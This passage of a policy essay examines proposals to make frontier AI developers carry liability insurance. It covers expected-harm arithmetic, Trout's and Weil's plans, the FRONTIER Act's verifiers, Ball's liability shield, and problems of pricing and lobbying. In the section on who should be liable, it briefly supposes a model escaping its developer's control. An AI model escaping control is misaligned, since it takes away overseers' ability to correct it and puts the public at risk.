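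A developer's managers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but much less than the harm would justify. In the interview with Filan, Weil imagines a project with a 1 in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 per cent chance of earning $100 billion. The expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, the expected harm is:

8 billion × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $80 billion

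The project's expected harm to the world exceeds its expected benefit even if future generations aren't counted, but a company that will never have to pay the $80 billion still expects to gain from it.

Only a charge imposed before the catastrophe can change the company's decision. Damages for near misses can do this only if a near miss happens first, while Trout's fee could be charged without one.

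The calculation also shows that a fee works as a price only when the risk is very small. A developer that could afford $10 billion for a training run could pay for at most a 1 in 8 million chance of extinction. But Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 per cent. If one model accounted for a thousandth of that risk, its fee would be $4 trillion. No developer would pay that, so a government that accepted the survey's estimate and charged the fee would in effect ban the model, which it could do more simply by refusing a licence.

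## Proposals to make frontier AI developers insure

Nobody could insure against human extinction, but many smaller catastrophes would leave victims able to sue and insurers able to pay them. Trout and Weil both want the law to require frontier AI developers to insure against these smaller catastrophes. Trout favours a single specialised insurer, while Weil wants insurers to compete for developers' business and to do the work that lawmakers plan to give to private auditors.

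### A broad mandate and a narrow one

In the 2024 paper, Trout borrows from nuclear law. A developer would be liable for harm from a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Lawmakers would have to define such events, for example by the size of the loss or by whether a biological weapon or a power grid was involved. Liability would be strict, although the developer could argue that victims had made their own losses worse. Victims could sue only the developer and not, say, a hospital that used its model. The law would make the developer buy insurance, and would cap its liability well above what it could pay.

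Making only the developer liable avoids insuring the same accident twice. If victims could also sue a hospital that used the model, both companies would need cover, and insurers would have to set aside capital for each. The drawback is that the hospital has less reason to use the model carefully. Trout replies that developers are better placed to prevent these accidents, and increasingly so as systems act more on their own. This argument is convincing when a model escapes its developer's control, but less so when a customer switches off the safeguards.

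The 2025 article compares two versions of the insurance duty. The broad version would require many developers and businesses that use AI to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, and insurers could add exclusions. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business and mostly wait to see what claims arise. Trout also expects them to exclude catastrophes if the law allows it, and the largest companies to insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

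Trout prefers a law that applies only to the few frontier developers, and only to named catastrophes. These would include the failure of critical infrastructure and harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which insurers usually exclude. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong credit rating. A pure captive, which insures only its owner, would not qualify.

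The hypothetical firm has $2 billion of its own and causes $15 million of expected harm a year. A $100 million policy would raise the share of that harm the firm bears from 13 to 14 per cent, or leave it at 13 per cent if the policy excluded catastrophes. A $2 billion policy would raise the share to 27 per cent.

Trout doubts that insurers would sell one developer much more than $500 million of this cover, so the narrow law would need a new insurer. Trout thinks the best outcome would be a mutual owned by the developers. If they failed to set one up, the government could force insurance companies into a joint underwriting association, a pool that covers a risk insurers would rather avoid. Developers would have a reason to set up the mutual, because it would return any surplus to them, while a pool would keep it. For much smaller policies, insurers suggested to Trout a price of 6 to 10 per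 cent of the limit. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, proposes trying the mutual first and mandating insurance only if that fails. American insurers are exempt from much antitrust law, but not from its rules against boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer. This protection would matter more once insurance was compulsory, because if the mutual were the only insurer, its members could keep a new competitor out of the market by refusing it a policy or overcharging it. The law would need to provide an appeals process or a pool to cover developers that the mutual rejected.

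Trout works for AIUC, the AI insurance company, but finished the research for the 2025 article before joining, and the company did not pay for it.

### Whether rich developers should have to buy cover

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, propose making insurance compulsory only where an activity could do serious harm and the liable company might be unable to pay for it. They were responding to the European Parliament, which in 2020 asked the European Commission for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. Faure and Li object that a system can be classed as high-risk even if it is unlikely to cause losses large enough to bankrupt a company. For example, the draft EU AI Act classed recruitment software as high-risk because it threatened applicants' dignity, though a hiring mistake is unlikely to cause losses that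 large.

The invented firm meets both conditions, because frontier AI could do serious harm and the firm could not pay for even a $5 billion accident. A company with $500 billion could pay for a hundred such accidents, and a $2 billion policy would add almost nothing to what it could pay towards a trillion-dollar one. Trout's mandate would therefore mostly insure the richest developers against losses they could pay for anyway.

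In their case, Trout relies on the other reasons for carelessness, such as overconfidence, which an outside insurer could help correct. This is why Trout wants to bar pure captives. Faure and Li would let companies use self-insurance, bank guarantees or shared funds, as long as the money was available. They cite BP, which had no outside cover for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and still paid enormous damages.

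BP's approach is good enough if the law's only purpose is to make sure victims get paid, but it does not provide an independent assessment of the danger before an accident. To get one, the law might require a rich developer to buy $200 million of outside cover and accept the developer's own money for the rest of the $2 billion. Insurers seem to examine policies above about $100 million much more closely, so that might be enough to get a careful assessment.

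Trout would cap liability, but Faure and Li also point out that lawmakers can limit the compulsory insurance without doing so. Leaving liability uncapped is better for regulating the richest companies, since a $200 billion cap would shield $300 billion of a $500 billion company's assets from claims.

### The bills and laws so far

American lawmakers have mostly turned to auditors instead of insurers. The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department that judges whether a developer has done enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The requirement would apply to developers that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously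 injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The government could also suspend a model that posed an imminent danger of such a catastrophe.

The bill would not require insurance. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, lists no such duty. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September and that its other lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed the idea of outside reviews.

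The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Insurance is not on that list, so a state might still be able to require it. A state law that made insurers inspect developers would be harder to defend, because it would closely resemble independent verification.

State measures have also relied on verifiers. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that sets up a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. Weil describes both measures and mentions no duty to insure in either.

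A liability shield like the one in SB 813 would also undermine any insurance requirement. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. A shield that blocked many claims against a developer would lower its premium without making it safer.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, takes the opposite approach to SB 813 in its model bill for states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. Victims could claim the full amount from any frontier developer that helped build the model, and the bill sets no cap on damages.

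The model bill does not require insurance either. In a summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute warns that one failure could do more harm than any insurer could absorb. That is a good reason not to rely on insurance alone, but partial cover could still help. The bill would make claims easier to win, and an insurance mandate would supply money to pay them.

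### Insurers in place of verifiers

Weil's July 2026 essay, published six days after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, argues for amending the Act. The amended Act would require developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, and insurers would take over the verifiers' job. An insurer could do its own evaluation of the developer or hire specialists, and it would write safety rules into the policy. The government would set the minimum and check that insurers had enough capital.

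| | Trout's 2024 plan | Trout's 2025 plan | Weil's 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Frontier developers | The few developers at the very frontier | Frontier developers |
| Which harms | Critical AI Occurrences | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them | Harms that private capital can pay for |
| Liability rule | Strict and capped, with only the developer liable | Preferably without fault, with only the developer liable | Liability with no immunity |
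| How much cover | Not specified | $2 billion or more | A minimum set by the government |
| Which insurers | A pool of insurers or a mutual | A mutual or a compulsory pool, but no pure captives | Competing licensed insurers |

Weil objects to the verifiers because developers would choose and pay them. A verifier would have a reason to be lenient to keep a client, and developers could move to whichever verifier has the least demanding requirements. On this argument, competition between verifiers would lower standards, although their supporters expect it to raise them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose the agencies that rated them, and Weil argues that this pushed the agencies towards leniency.

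The FRONTIER Act has some defences against this, though the developer would still choose its own verifier. Verifiers would have to show they were independent of the AI industry, officials could order extra assessments, and the GAO would report on verifiers' independence every year.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) offers a cleverer defence. (Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes verifiers.) In his voluntary scheme, developers certified by a licensed verifier would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. If a verifier proved negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose that protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier that was lenient with other developers. Fathom (2026) likewise cites the power to revoke licences in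 defence of the FRONTIER Act.

Ball's threat to revoke a verifier's licence works only if developers would lose legal protection as a result, and the FRONTIER Act would not give them any. Under the Act, a developer whose verifier lost its licence would only have to hire another. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, and even in his scheme, officials might hesitate to revoke the licence of a verifier that served three of the five largest developers, because all three would lose their protection at once.

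Weil also argues that policing verifiers takes the same expertise that the government is supposed to lack. If officials could reliably tell a lax assessment from a rigorous one, there would be much less need for private verifiers. This overstates the problem a little, since checking work is often easier than doing it. An official who couldn't test the model might still notice that a verifier never looked at a developer's security logs. But the office overseeing verifiers would still need capable staff, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing so little to set it up.

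Defenders of verifiers cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers now pay to test their products. Weil replies that a toaster might burn the people who buy it, so they want a label they can trust. Much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never used the model, so a developer would lose few customers by choosing a lenient verifier.

Weil's argument is strongest on who pays when an assessment is wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone. The verifier could lose its licence, possibly before any accident, which gives it a real incentive to be careful. But if a verifier that earns $20 million a year overlooked a fault that caused a $2 billion accident, it might lose its business, while an insurer in its place could lose $2 billion.

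But developers would choose and pay their insurers too. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of using up a $2 billion policy, for an expected payout of $20 million a year. An insurer that charges only $10 million a year to win the developer's business has a 90 per cent chance of collecting $100 million over ten years without a claim. The managers who set that price may look very successful. In cyber insurance, pressure from customers and brokers kept insurers' checks light even though the insurers had money at stake.

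Trout's single insurer would not risk losing a customer to a more lenient rival. But if it were a mutual, the developers would own the body that judged them, a conflict of interest similar to the one Weil sees in verifiers. Still, each member would have a reason to be strict with the others, since it would help pay for their accidents.

Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, where an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep public oversight for those risks, which weakens his point about expertise, because the government would still need people who understood AI well enough to oversee them. Even checking an insurer's capital requires estimating how likely very large claims are.

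A compromise would be to keep the licensed verifiers but let the insurers choose and pay them. Weil's proposal already allows insurers to hire outside evaluators. The verifier would then work for a company that loses money, up to the policy limit, if the assessment is too lenient. The verifier would still report to the government on the danger of losses above that limit.

Ball's deeper objection is that courts should not make developers pay for what their customers do. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will become a similarly basic technology. He adds that only about half of the compensation in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims. If lawmakers agreed with him, insurers would have little reason to care about misuse, because they would rarely have to pay for it.

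The comparison with telephones is weak because a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a phone company cannot block lies told over its lines. Ball's shield would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it would not have protected OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. But it might cover a pandemic that a customer started with a model's help. Ball suggests that lawmakers could restrict the shield to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, which would leave catastrophes for insurers to price.

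### No loss history

Sceptics doubt that insurers can price AI catastrophes without data on past losses. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer cover, and that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. The nuclear example supports his argument less than he suggests because, according to Trout, nobody would insure the first nuclear plants until the government intervened.

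In the 2026 essay, Trout argues that AI should be easier to price than early nuclear power, because an insurer can cheaply attack a working model to see how it fails. Such a test could measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, but the price of catastrophe cover also depends on how often somebody would succeed in using that advice to start a pandemic, which the test could not measure.

Trout (2025) also examines how insurers have priced other catastrophes, and concludes that they do fairly well with dangers they have thought of, such as nuclear accidents and the deaths that a pandemic would cause. They did badly with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long lockdowns of 2020, which they had not foreseen. Trout would therefore require insurers to search regularly for new threats from AI. This is sensible, but part of Trout's evidence for the successes is that the business has been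 profitable, as insurance against a rare disaster usually is until the disaster happens.

### Models that change within months

Because a policy could be out of date soon after an insurer priced it, Weil proposes that each policy last a year and cover the developer's whole business, not one model. Workers' compensation insurance already works like this. The employer pays a premium based on its expected payroll, and the insurer adjusts it at the end of the year. Under Weil's proposal, the insurer would also reassess an AI developer immediately after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, unexpectedly strong capabilities or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it).

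An insurer can wait to see how a change turns out if the developer can reverse it. If a new agent turns out to be reckless, for example, the insurer can demand that the developer restrict it. But nobody can recall published weights, so the insurer would have to approve their release beforehand. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would hold a developer liable for five years after such a release. If the developer published the weights in 2027 and somebody used them in an attack in 2030, an insurer whose policy covered accidents during 2030 would pay for a release it might have had no chance to prevent. The insurer that approved the release should keep some of the risk for all five years.

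Trout adds that cyber insurers have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. An AI insurer could watch for changes in a similar way, provided the developer gave it access to unreleased models.

### Lobbying for weaker liability

Insurers that have to pay for AI accidents might lobby for laws that reduce developers' liability. Trout replies that victims' lawyers also lobby, and that courts tend to award more when they know a defendant is insured. Trout also cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little sign of influence from insurers.

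Larger awards would give insurers more reason to lobby. The study is the best of these replies, but it is only a rough guide to how a mutual owned by a few very rich developers would behave. Those developers can already lobby for themselves, so the mutual might not add much to their influence, but it could make their case sound like neutral advice about what is insurable. Lawmakers could reduce the opportunity for such lobbying by writing the liability rule and the minimum cover into the same law, so that nobody could weaken one without reopening the other.

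### Insurance instead of regulation

If insurers inspect developers, the government may never build the expertise to do so itself. Trout considers this a serious concern, but replies that private and public regulation can help each other. Insurers sometimes test a safety measure before the government makes it compulsory, as happened with airbags. The threat of government action can also keep private inspectors strict. That threat is credible only if the government knows enough to act, so Trout's reply depends on the government having some of the expertise that critics fear it will never build.

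If Congress added an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act without changing the rest, developers would still have to report serious incidents, and officials could still suspend a dangerous model. A law that exempted developers from these rules in return for insuring would be much riskier, because the insurer has little reason to look for harm above its policy limit and nobody else would be responsible for doing so.
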